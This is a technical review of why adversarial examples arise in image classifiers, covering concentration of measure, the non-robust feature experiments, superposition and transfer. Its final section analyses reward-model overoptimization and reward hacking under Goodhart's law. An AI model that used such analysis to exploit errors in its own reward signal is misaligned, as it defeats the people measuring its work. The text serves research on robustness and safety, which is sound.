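Shafahi and colleagues also show that adding pixels does not by itself make adversarial examples harder to avoid. If each pixel of an MNIST digit becomes a block of b × b identical pixels, any classifier for the small images can be converted into one for the large images, and all distances between images are multiplied by b. The change needed to fool the best possible classifier therefore grows in proportion to the image's width. Ordinarily trained networks were much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which they attribute to weaknesses in training. Adversarially trained networks followed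 the predicted scaling.

CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool than classifiers for MNIST digits enlarged to twice their width, with or without adversarial training. The images were nearly the same size, with 3,072 values for CIFAR-10 and 3,136 for the enlarged digits. Shafahi and colleagues think the difference is at least partly because photographs vary in more complex ways than digits and are less concentrated. The datasets differ in other ways, including how hard they are to classify, so the comparison does not isolate that cause.

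### Predicting adversarial distance from errors in noise

Nobody can write down the distribution of real photographs, but the distribution of noisy versions of one photograph is easy to describe. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used these noisy versions to test for similar geometry in real image classifiers.

They added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and measured the share μ of noisy copies that the classifier got wrong. If the boundary near the photograph is flat, the distance from the clean photograph to the nearest error is exactly

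d = σ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

The formula for spheres has the same form, with 1/√n in place of σ, because 1/√n is the standard deviation of each coordinate.

For example, suppose σ is 0.1 and the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. The formula gives a distance of 0.23 to the nearest error. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, the noise has a length of about 5.54, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy. Random noise is spread over all directions, so only a small part of it points towards the boundary, whereas an attack moves entirely in that direction.

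Ford and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks trained in several ways. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and used an attack to estimate the distance to the nearest error. Most results were close to the flat-boundary prediction. The adversarially trained network fit it worst, with errors farther away than predicted.

In one ImageNet example, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.08. From that rate, the formula predicted a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, fairly close to the 0.189 at which an attack found one. But an attack that allowed any wrong label found an error at a distance of 0.024. A distance calculated from the error rate for one label can therefore be much larger than the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

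The formula for the clean photograph assumes a flat boundary, but for the noisy copies Ford and colleagues could use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which applies to any boundary. It implies that the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ). The distances measured for the five networks they compared were already close to this limit. The theorem does not apply directly to a clean photograph, because the photograph is at the centre of the noise distribution, where samples almost never fall.

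This evidence does not settle whether adversarial examples are on or off the data manifold. The errors that Ford and colleagues measured are on the manifold if "the data" means noisy photographs, but most of the noisy copies are off it if "the data" means the original CIFAR-10 photographs. Their results show that errors in noise and adversarial examples are closely connected, which could be true in either case.

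Training on noisy images did not remove errors on new ones. One CIFAR-10 network trained this way reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. Lack of exposure to noise is therefore not the only cause of these errors.

Ford and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy in noise to check whether a defence works. Several published defences had appeared to stop attacks only because they hid the gradients that attacks follow, and none of those that Ford and colleagues tested improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. But a defence can fail this check and still help. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small changes better without becoming more accurate in noise, because its boundary was far from flat.

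### Testing the argument on handwritten digits

The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes two lines of work on concentration. Some papers prove that adversarial examples are inevitable for certain distributions. Others estimate how concentrated a real dataset is and use the estimate to calculate an upper limit on how robust any classifier could be. Gilmer and colleagues made a simple estimate of this kind for MNIST, and the result is evidence against extending their theorem to real images.

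They looked for a set that covers 1% of the digits but is far from most of them. They found the direction in pixel space along which MNIST digits vary most, then placed a flat boundary across it so that 1% of the training images lay on the far side. The region beyond the boundary also contained 1% of the test images, and the average distance from the test images to it was 6.59.

| Error set on MNIST | Measure | Average distance |
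|---|---|---|
| Constructed along the direction of greatest variation | 0.01 | 6.59 |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 0.007 | 1.3 |
| Adversarially trained network | 0.014 | 5.0 |
| Constructed along a direction of little variation | 0.0001 | 0.084 |

A theorem about MNIST that uses only the error rate cannot guarantee that a 1% error set is closer than 6.59 on average. The ordinary network's errors were at about a fifth of that distance, so something other than its error rate must explain why they were so near. The adversarially trained network had twice as many test errors, but its nearest errors were almost four times farther away than the ordinary network's. That distance is probably an overestimate, because attacks may miss the nearest error.

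MNIST differs from a sphere because digits vary much more in some directions than in others. If the data have a normal distribution with standard deviation s along some direction, the distance to a flat boundary across that direction is about sΦ⁻¹(1 − μ). On the unit sphere, s is 1/√n in every direction, so no boundary can be far away. On MNIST, the two constructed sets would correspond to s of about 2.8 and 0.02. An accurate classifier can therefore have distant errors if they lie along directions of large variation, but even extremely rare errors can be close if they lie along directions of little variation.

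These distances are to any misclassified image, including ones that don't look like digits. If we count only errors that are real digits, the constructed set is at least as far away, which makes the gap between MNIST and the sphere larger.

### Under-sampled spheres and low-dimensional data

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell object that the spheres were under-sampled. A nearest-neighbour classifier would be correct everywhere on the inner sphere if every point there were within 0.3 of an inner training point, since the outer sphere is at least that far away. Covering a sphere this densely in 500 dimensions would take more than 10²⁶⁰ points, whereas the ReLU network trained on 50 million.

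The objection does not affect the theorem, which applies to any classifier with errors, whatever their cause. It does offer a reason why the network had errors. But the quadratic network learned a perfect solution from a similar number of points because its formula matches the task, so the way a network generalizes matters as well as the number of training points.

No realistic training set could cover a 499-dimensional surface, but real images may lie on surfaces of much lower dimension, as Haldar and colleagues' estimates for CIFAR-10 suggest. On a unit sphere in 20 dimensions, a model with a 1% error rate can have an average distance to the nearest error of up to about 0.5, five times the limit in 500 dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues' attack also stopped finding errors in fewer than 100 dimensions. If real images have so few dimensions, concentration of measure gives little reason to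 expect on-manifold errors near every image.

The Squiggles experiment by Kindermans and Staats supports the same conclusion, because attacks confined to the manifold succeeded on few curves. If the curves had behaved like points on a high-dimensional sphere, a fairly short search would have found errors near most of them. The errors on curves also tended to lie near the true boundary between the classes, while the errors on the spheres had no such boundary nearby on the manifold.

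### When a robust classifier exists

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what the data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. They suppose that some classifier is wrong on at most a share δ of inputs, even when an attacker can move each input by a distance ε. They prove that at least one class must then have at least 1 − δ of its probability in a region with volume no greater than

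C · exp(−nε)

where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. Data that fit into such a small region are called localized. Pal and colleagues use the word "concentrated", which is easy to confuse with concentration of measure.

A point is safe only if it lies inside the region with the correct label, at least ε from the boundary. In high dimensions, removing a thin outer layer from a region removes nearly all of its volume. For a ball of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, removing a layer of thickness 0.1 leaves 0.9⁵⁰⁰ of the volume, or about 10⁻²³. Unless a class is localized, almost none of it can fit into the remaining volume.

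Localization alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues prove that one exists if the classes are localized in regions that are far enough apart. They give an example on a sphere where Shafahi and colleagues' guarantee fails. Members of one class are equally likely to be at any distance up to 0.1 from a chosen point, and the other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A flat boundary separates the two classes. An attacker who can move points by 0.01 can push only the outermost tenth of the first class across it, and in high dimensions almost none of the second class is close enough to cross.

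The concentric spheres also meet these conditions. A sphere's surface has no volume in the surrounding space, and the two spheres are 0.3 apart, so a classifier with its boundary midway between them stays correct under any change shorter than 0.15. The ReLU network still had errors on the inner sphere. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem generally shows only that a robust classifier exists, not how to find one.

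### What happens as real images get larger

*The Role of Input Dimensionality* measured localization and vulnerability on photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated images that the classifier had to trace to the program that made them. It shrank each image to several sizes, which changed the number of pixels but not the subject.

To measure localization, the researchers fitted a box around the images of each class, with its sides along the directions in which the images varied most, and wrote its volume as exp(−λn). A larger λ means the class occupies less of the space. For the seed photographs, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. To have enough images, they made at least 30,000 per class by flipping, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. These may vary less than the same number of new photographs would, so the boxes could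 be too small and λ too high.

With values of λ this high, the inevitability theorem gives no useful guarantee about realistic attacks. For food photographs at 64 × 64 pixels, the average λ was 1.53. The corrected formula becomes useful only when the mean squared change per pixel value exceeds about λ/π, or 0.49, and a change that large would destroy the image. Real attacks fooled the most robust network on 90% of the images with a mean squared change of only 0.000316.

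The researchers then attacked 192 networks, covering four designs, four types of training or defence, four image sizes and the three datasets. The table gives results for the most robust network at the smallest and largest sizes. The first two columns of numbers show the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The last two show these changes as total lengths.

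| Images | Change per value, 64 × 64 | Change per value, 400 × 400 | Length, 64 × 64 | Length, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.000667 | 0.0000432 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 0.000316 | 0.0000568 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated | 0.0000711 | 0.00000308 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The change per value fell by a factor of about 6 for food, 15 for seeds and 23 for AI-generated images. A less visible change could therefore fool a classifier on the larger images, even though the classes in those images were more localized and a robust classifier might have been possible in principle.

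The total length of the attack still grew, by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.6. If these images had behaved like MNIST digits enlarged by repeating pixels, the length needed to fool the best possible classifier would have grown by a factor of 6.25. If the length had stayed constant, as in the cube theorem with a fixed U, the change per value would have fallen by a factor of 39. The measurements lie between the two predictions. Larger photographs also contain fine patterns that smaller ones lack, and a network can learn to rely on them. The study does not establish whether the greater vulnerability comes from the geometry of the data or from the design of the networks.

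## Testing whether an adversarial pattern is a real signal in the data

If a network relies on fine patterns in photographs, an attacker can add one class's pattern to a picture of another. Suppose a faint texture appears in most photographs of planes and in few photographs of dogs. Ordinary photographs never show a dog with the plane texture, so the altered image lies outside the data. But the network learned from ordinary photographs that the texture goes with planes. Its answer therefore comes from a real pattern in the data, whereas the off-manifold explanation would call it an accident of extrapolation and the on-manifold explanation would call it a rare error on the data.

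### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, developed this idea and a way to test it. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, they define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

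It is robust if it still correlates with the label when an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is called non-robust. Ordinary training minimizes error only on unaltered examples, so a network will use both robust and non-robust features.

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a model in which each class follows a Gaussian distribution. Suppose that in such a model a visible measurement averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A faint measurement averages +0.05 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best possible classifier goes by the sign of

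4 × visible + 125 × faint

The classifier that uses both the visible and the faint measurements gets 0.07% of inputs wrong, compared with 2.3% for one that uses only the visible measurement. It gives a typical member of the first class a score of 10.25. If an attacker lowers that member's faint measurement by 0.1, the score drops to −2.25 and the classifier's answer changes.

The altered input is rare in both classes. Its faint measurement is five standard deviations from the first class's average, and its visible measurement is four from the second's. The second class is therefore about 90 times as likely as the first to produce it. A person who sees only the visible measurement would call the classifier's answer wrong, but it is the better guess under the data distribution, and more training data would not change it.

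### Training a network on the wrong labels

To find out whether real attacks work this way, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier and chose a target class t for each training image x. They then searched within a small distance ε of x (0.5 on CIFAR-10) for the image x′ that minimized L(x′, t), the classifier's penalty when t is treated as the correct label. They labelled each altered image t and trained a new classifier from scratch on these images alone. They then tested the new classifier on unaltered images with their correct labels.

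In one version, t was random, so the visible content of an image was almost no help in predicting its new label. The other used a fixed rule that, for example, labeled every cat "deer", so the visible content pointed to the wrong class. The table gives accuracy on the unaltered test images. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
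|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, targets from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. Under the fixed rule, a classifier that had learned only the visible content would label a new photograph of a cat as a deer and score close to zero. The trained classifier scored 43.7%, which is hard to explain unless it had learned the faint patterns and recognized them in ordinary photographs of the right class.

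This counts against the claim that the function is arbitrary at the inputs the attack reaches. Suppose the attack had exploited only leftover weights, which respond to directions in which real photographs do not vary. The second classifier could have learned to call the added pattern "deer", but photographs of real deer would not contain that pattern, so learning it would not have helped on the test images. It also would not have helped if the attack had exploited a boundary tilted to fit chance patterns in the training set. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, make the same argument about any feature that does not generalize to natural images.

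The experiment does not show whether the altered images lie on the data manifold. In Haldar and colleagues' theory, for example, a network learns real differences between the classes, and an attacker can exploit them by leaving the manifold.

### Other ways the second network could have learned

Faint traces of visible features could also explain some of the accuracy. Suppose a robust feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.1. That is too little to reverse its sign, but the attacker can still push it slightly towards a randomly chosen target label. The feature then correlates weakly with that label, and a new network can learn the correlation. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such traces accounted for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random-target version. They cannot easily explain the fixed-rule result,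 because the visible features in that version remain correlated with the wrong labels.

The definition of a non-robust feature is also too loose to settle whether an adversarial pattern is a real signal. Goh showed in a separate comment that adding a robust, useful feature to a brittle, useless one produces a feature that is useful and non-robust. A linear model with large leftover weights fits this description, even though an attack on it exploits only the useless part. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such cases, but point out that a network trained on the resulting fixed-rule images would not generalize.

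A further objection is that the second network may simply copy the first. Engstrom and colleagues reply that copying could not produce good accuracy unless the copied features worked on ordinary images. That is right, but it leaves open how much those features contributed to the attack. In a linear model with weights w and random targets t = ±1, the strongest attack of length ε adds tεw/‖w‖ to each image. If the second model starts from zero, its first training step points along the average of t times the altered image, which is close to

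εw/‖w‖

The second model therefore begins as a scaled copy of the first and is just as accurate. This happens even if the leftover part of w is three times as long as the useful part, and so produces 90% of the attack's effect. A positive result with random targets thus shows that the pattern contains some real signal, but doesn't show that the signal caused most of the attack's effect. Networks are harder to copy than linear models, but the same caution applies to them.

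### Attacks that carry no usable signal

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for adversarial examples that would fail the relabelling test. He trained one CIFAR-10 network f to attack and ten more networks fᵢ of the same design from different random starts. His attack minimized

L(f, x, target class) + average of L(fᵢ, x, true class)

The first term pushes f towards the wrong answer, and the second keeps the other ten networks' answers correct. He then measured how often the examples fooled a newly trained network, and repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule. "Shifted" accuracy counts an answer as right if it matches the rule, for example if the network answers "deer" for a cat.

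| Limit on the change | Attack | Fools f | Fools a new network | Accuracy, true labels | Accuracy, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per pixel | Ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Per pixel | Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Total length | Ordinary | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Total length | Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nearly every image therefore had a second kind of adversarial example nearby. These examples fooled only f, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about the target class. Nakkiran pictures the ordinary attack as a mixture of an on-manifold "feature" component and an off-manifold "random" one, and his own attack as using only the random one, but he did not measure distances to the manifold. The second term in his loss may also strengthen faint signals of the true class. A new network would learn to connect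 those signals with the shifted label, which would lower its accuracy on the true labels even if some signal of the target class remained.

He also built a problem with no faint signal. The images are all black or all white, with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet18 trained on 10,000 images was still robust after one pass through the data. Once it had trained long enough to fit 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to change its answer on almost every test image.

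These errors came from overfitting, but they may still be close to the data. The pixel noise ranges over ±0.1, so a shift of 0.01 moves only about 5% of the pixels outside their usual range. An error specific to one network is therefore not necessarily off-manifold.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing the faults of individual models will not remove all adversarial examples. They also saw Nakkiran's result as support for a link between transfer and learnable signal, since networks learned nothing from the examples that fooled no other network. They added that in their own experiments, networks trained under the fixed rule followed the faint patterns more than the visible content. With Nakkiran's ordinary attacks, networks did the same under the limit on total length, but followed the visible content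 more under the limit per pixel.

### Later tests of the feature account

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to sort individual adversarial examples into the two kinds. They trained four extra copies of the attacked network from different random starts and averaged their outputs. Their score is

(change in the average output caused by the attack) / (usual difference in output between ordinary images of the two classes)

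A score near 1 means that the copies classify the altered image as a different class, and a score near 0 means that the attack exploited a fault in one network. On CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers, weak attacks produced many examples with scores near 0, while stronger attacks mostly changed features that the copies shared.

Crawford and colleagues checked the distinction by randomly flipping, cropping, rotating and recolouring the altered images, as they had the training images. With ordinary attacks of up to 16/255 per pixel, 95.1% of the images kept the target label. With Nakkiran's method, only 3.9% kept it, and 85.7% went back to the original label. The score measures agreement between networks, so a shared mistake with no basis in the data would also count as a feature. The researchers acknowledge that their assumption may fail for some designs and datasets, and that the two kinds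 probably form a continuum.

The evidence from removing non-robust features is weaker than the evidence from relabelling. Ilyas and colleagues built images that kept only what an adversarially trained network responded to, and ordinary training on them produced a partly robust classifier. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, accuracy under attacks of 8/255 was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They conclude that the filtered images still contained non-robust features.

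Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether the faint patterns, or non-robust features, are useful outside ordinary classification. They used training methods that need no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image or removing noise from it. Robust and natural features were much more useful there than non-robust ones, which they call "paradigm-wise shortcuts". This narrows the sense in which the patterns are "real" but does not overturn the relabelling result, because a pattern can predict a label well and still be of little help in reconstructing a picture.

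### Features that share directions inside a network

A network may also respond to an added pattern because of how it stores features. A layer with 512 units has only 512 perpendicular directions, but it can represent more features than that if their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with length 1, the layer's reading for feature j is

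aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all other features i

Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so the features that overlap a target feature add little to its reading, but an attacker can activate many features slightly. If 100 features each overlap the target by 0.1, activating each at a strength of 0.1 adds 1 to the target's reading, as much as activating the target feature at full strength.

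*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small models became easier to attack as they packed in more features per dimension, but left open how much this matters in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that this packing, called superposition, may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In models that represented 100 features with 20 units, they found that more superposition meant more vulnerability, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. For an image classifier, they had to estimate the active features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a layer's activity into features. A multi-step attack raised the number of active features in the last layer from 126 to 351. This fits their account, but they could not change the classifier's superposition to test whether its vulnerability would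 change too. They suggest that training on relabelled adversarial examples works because the attacks contain mixtures of useful features.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used an artificial task in which they could recompute the true label after every attack. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded and closely followed the direction predicted from the overlaps between features.

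Their results on photographs depend heavily on how much they compress the network. They inserted a narrow layer before the output of a CIFAR-10 classifier and compared each attack's effect on the classes with the effect predicted from the overlaps. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Overlap between classes at the output therefore explains little about attacks on the less compressed network, though overlaps in earlier layers might explain more.

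Stevinson and colleagues expect these attacks to leave the data manifold, because natural images do not activate features in such combinations. They argue this from theory and did not measure it. They also argue that the network's response off the manifold can be predicted from what it learned on the data.

### What transfer between networks shows

Szegedy and colleagues found the first evidence that networks share adversarial errors when they trained networks on two halves of MNIST, including one network of a different design. The table shows how often digits altered to fool one network also fooled another, first with the smallest change that worked (about 0.06) and then after enlarging that change to 0.1.

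| Second network | Smallest change | Enlarged change |
|---|---|---|
| Different design, same half | 6–26% | 96–98% |
| Same design, other half | 6–8% | 27–43% |
| Different design, other half | 5–8% | 22–50% |
| Any, with random noise instead | 2–3% | 3% |

Enlarged changes often fooled a second network too, even when both its design and its training digits differed from the first network's. The low rates for the smallest changes are harder to interpret because those changes only just cross the first network's boundary. They could fail on a second network whose boundary is slightly different, even if both networks relied on the same pattern.

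Ilyas and colleagues later linked transfer to their relabelling test by training five network designs on fixed-rule images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. In the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues, transfer rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the data forced separately trained networks into the same arrangement of features.

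If an adversarial pattern transfers between networks, that is strong evidence against purely random extrapolation. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* makes this point about the intuition that each network has its own quirks on inputs it was not trained for. But networks could share errors either outside the data or within it. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks learn similar weights, which would explain shared errors off the data manifold. Networks with similar weights may also have difficulty with the same rare inputs on the manifold.

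### Running the test

An investigator should use the original attack with the same limit on how much it can change an input, because weak and strong attacks can exploit different patterns. Choosing target labels by the fixed rule is better than choosing them at random, because the rule ties the visible content to the wrong labels. Some of the new networks should have a different architecture from the attacked one, and the investigator should score all of them on both the true and the shifted labels.

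Two control training sets use the same shifted labels, one with unaltered images and the other with random noise added that is as large as the adversarial change. Networks trained on either set should do badly on the true labels. To measure transfer, the investigator also needs networks trained normally on separate data, and should try several sizes of adversarial change.

| Accuracy on true labels | Transfer | Most likely meaning |
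|---|---|---|
| Well above chance | High | The pattern predicts the label on ordinary data, and different networks rely on it |
| Well above chance | Low | The pattern contains a real signal, but the attack also depends on something specific to one network |
| No better than the controls | High | The networks share an error that has no useful signal behind it, perhaps because of their common design |
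| No better than the controls | Low | The attack exploits a fault in one network |

The first result rules out a purely arbitrary response, but the altered inputs could still be combinations that never occur in the data, so the investigator has to measure separately where they lie relative to the data. After the last result, retraining can help identify the fault. If smaller starting weights make the attack harder, leftover weights are a likely cause. If stopping training earlier or correcting wrong labels makes it harder, overfitting is more likely.

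## Separating selection from extrapolation in reward models

Studies of reward models usually start from a plot of proxy and gold reward against optimization strength. The gold reward tends to rise less than the proxy reward, and sometimes it falls. Researchers discuss both effects under Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

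*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that divides these failures into four types.

Regressional Goodhart, also known as the optimizer's curse, comes from choosing by a noisy score. If each output's proxy score is its true value plus an error, the output with the highest score probably has both a high value and a positive error. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

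Extremal Goodhart occurs when strong optimization reaches outputs where the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to score longer answers higher at any length. Optimization then produces answers so long that adding words no longer helps.

In causal Goodhart, the proxy relies on a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. Informative answers may tend to be long, for example, but padding an answer does not make it informative. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this.

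Regressional Goodhart roughly matches the on-manifold explanation, because the search picks the ordinary outputs that the reward model happens to overrate. Extremal Goodhart roughly matches the off-manifold explanation. Neither match is exact, because selection can also operate off the manifold, as when a search among gibberish strings favours the ones with errors that happen to raise their scores. An output can also be extreme without leaving the manifold. An answer that ranks first out of 10,000 is extreme, but the reference policy still generated it. Errors on ordinary outputs can also be systematic, such as a preference for long answers, which fits causal Goodhart better than random noise.

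### The best of 1,000 draws

Suppose an output's true value V and the reward model's error X are independent, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy score is U = V + X, which has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. We draw 1,000 outputs and keep the one with the highest U.

The highest of 1,000 standard normal values averages about 3.24. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives a general upper limit of √(2 log n), which is 3.72 here. The winner's proxy score therefore averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. To find its true value, we can use an identity that Gao and colleagues prove for independent normal variables:

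E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[U]) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

The two variances are equal here, so half of the winner's score is true value and half is error.

| Outputs drawn | KL divergence | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

The proxy score of 4.6 is twice the true value of 2.3, but the true value never falls, however many outputs we draw. Halving every proxy score would close the gap without changing which output is selected, so a gap like this is partly a matter of scale.

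The KL column comes from a short calculation. Let u be the share of the reference policy's outputs that score below a given output. For a random output, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n outputs, it has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the winners:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000 this is about 5.9 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The formula is exact when no two outputs have the same score. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) presents it as an upper bound.

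Best-of-n has another limit that matters more for the off-manifold explanation. It can select an output only if that output is among the n draws, so it can multiply the probability of any output, or any set of outputs, by at most n. If one in a trillion of the reference policy's outputs is gibberish, the best of 1,000 will be gibberish at most one time in a billion. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself and has no such limit.

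### How gold reward changes with optimization

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to imitate it. For each prompt, a policy generated two responses, and the gold model marked the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers made 100,000 such comparisons and held out 10% for testing. The policies were GPT-3 models that had first been trained on human demonstrations.

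They then optimized against each proxy by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. They shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged zero. With d = √KL, the gold reward closely followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and on the method. In both formulas, α drives the early rise and β produces the later decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, the gold reward would peak at a KL of 4, or about 150 draws, and return to zero at a KL of 16, or about 24 million draws. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gradually, returning to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

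Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit well when they tested it up to n = 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to the data used to choose it, but the formula describes the curve without identifying what makes the gold reward fall. They could not find a formula that fit the proxy scores satisfactorily.

Larger proxies had smaller β for both methods, so their gold rewards held up better under optimization. For best-of-n, α also changed smoothly with proxy size, while for reinforcement learning a single α fit every size. More training data raised gold rewards and reduced overoptimization, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly did better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not.

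They also suspected that two proxies with the same loss on the test comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size and amount of training data. The results weakly supported this, but a link between test loss and robustness to optimization would fit either explanation. Improvements from extra training data generally fit either explanation too.

Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it performed better to begin with. But the two peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold rewards.

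Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold reward leveled off earlier, much as it would if training had stopped early. The penalty allowed a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence, but not a higher gold reward. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. In this experiment, the penalty limited how far the policy moved from its starting point but did not lead it to better outputs at any given distance.

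### Whether unfamiliar text caused the decline

In the selection example, the proxy score and the true value both grow almost in proportion to √KL, but with different slopes. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the difference between the proxy's slope and α to regressional Goodhart. They expect β to come mainly from extremal Goodhart, because optimization moves the outputs away from the reward model's training distribution.

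They argue for this partly by elimination. The identity for normal variables implies that the gold reward always rises with the proxy reward, but in the experiments the gold reward eventually fell. They acknowledge that the fall could come either from noise that breaks the identity's assumptions or from another type of Goodhart. They favour the second explanation but do not test whether noise caused the fall.

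The best-of-n results are hard to explain only by text unlike the proxy's training data. Each selected response is an unmodified sample from the policy, and the proxy was trained on comparisons between pairs of policy responses. If the same policy wrote both, the selected responses come from the proxy's training distribution.

The winning responses come from the policy's own distribution, but they are very rare in it. With 60,000 draws, the winner typically ranks in about the top 1/60,000 of responses to its prompt. The 90,000 training comparisons contain at most 180,000 responses, so only about three of them would rank that high. Such a response is within the data if "the data" means everything the policy can produce, but the reward model had almost no training examples like it, so the two explanations are nearly the same here.

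A proxy can badly overrate an ordinary, fluent answer. One question from the experiments was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a proxy with 12 million parameters chose the correct answer, a sponge. With n = 100, it chose a fluent but wrong sentence about a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it chose a description of a pothole, which had a higher gold score than the sponge answer. Single questions are much noisier than averages, so this example illustrates the kind of error but doesn't explain the overall decline.

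Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither reward. But when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. This suggests that its later decline in gold reward didn't come mainly from strange text that only it could reach, since we would then expect it to have done clearly worse than best-of-n at the same proxy reward. The two methods' declines may still have had different causes.

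Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict the effect of repeatedly training a new reward model on fresh human judgments. Splitting a total distance d into k equal stages would add βd log k to the gold reward and leave the α term unchanged. On their interpretation, fresh judgments would therefore repair extremal Goodhart but not regressional Goodhart. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage.

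### Rare errors that are very large

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines the other possibility, that the errors do not behave like normal noise. In the paper, a distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Heavy-tailed errors are usually moderate but occasionally enormous.

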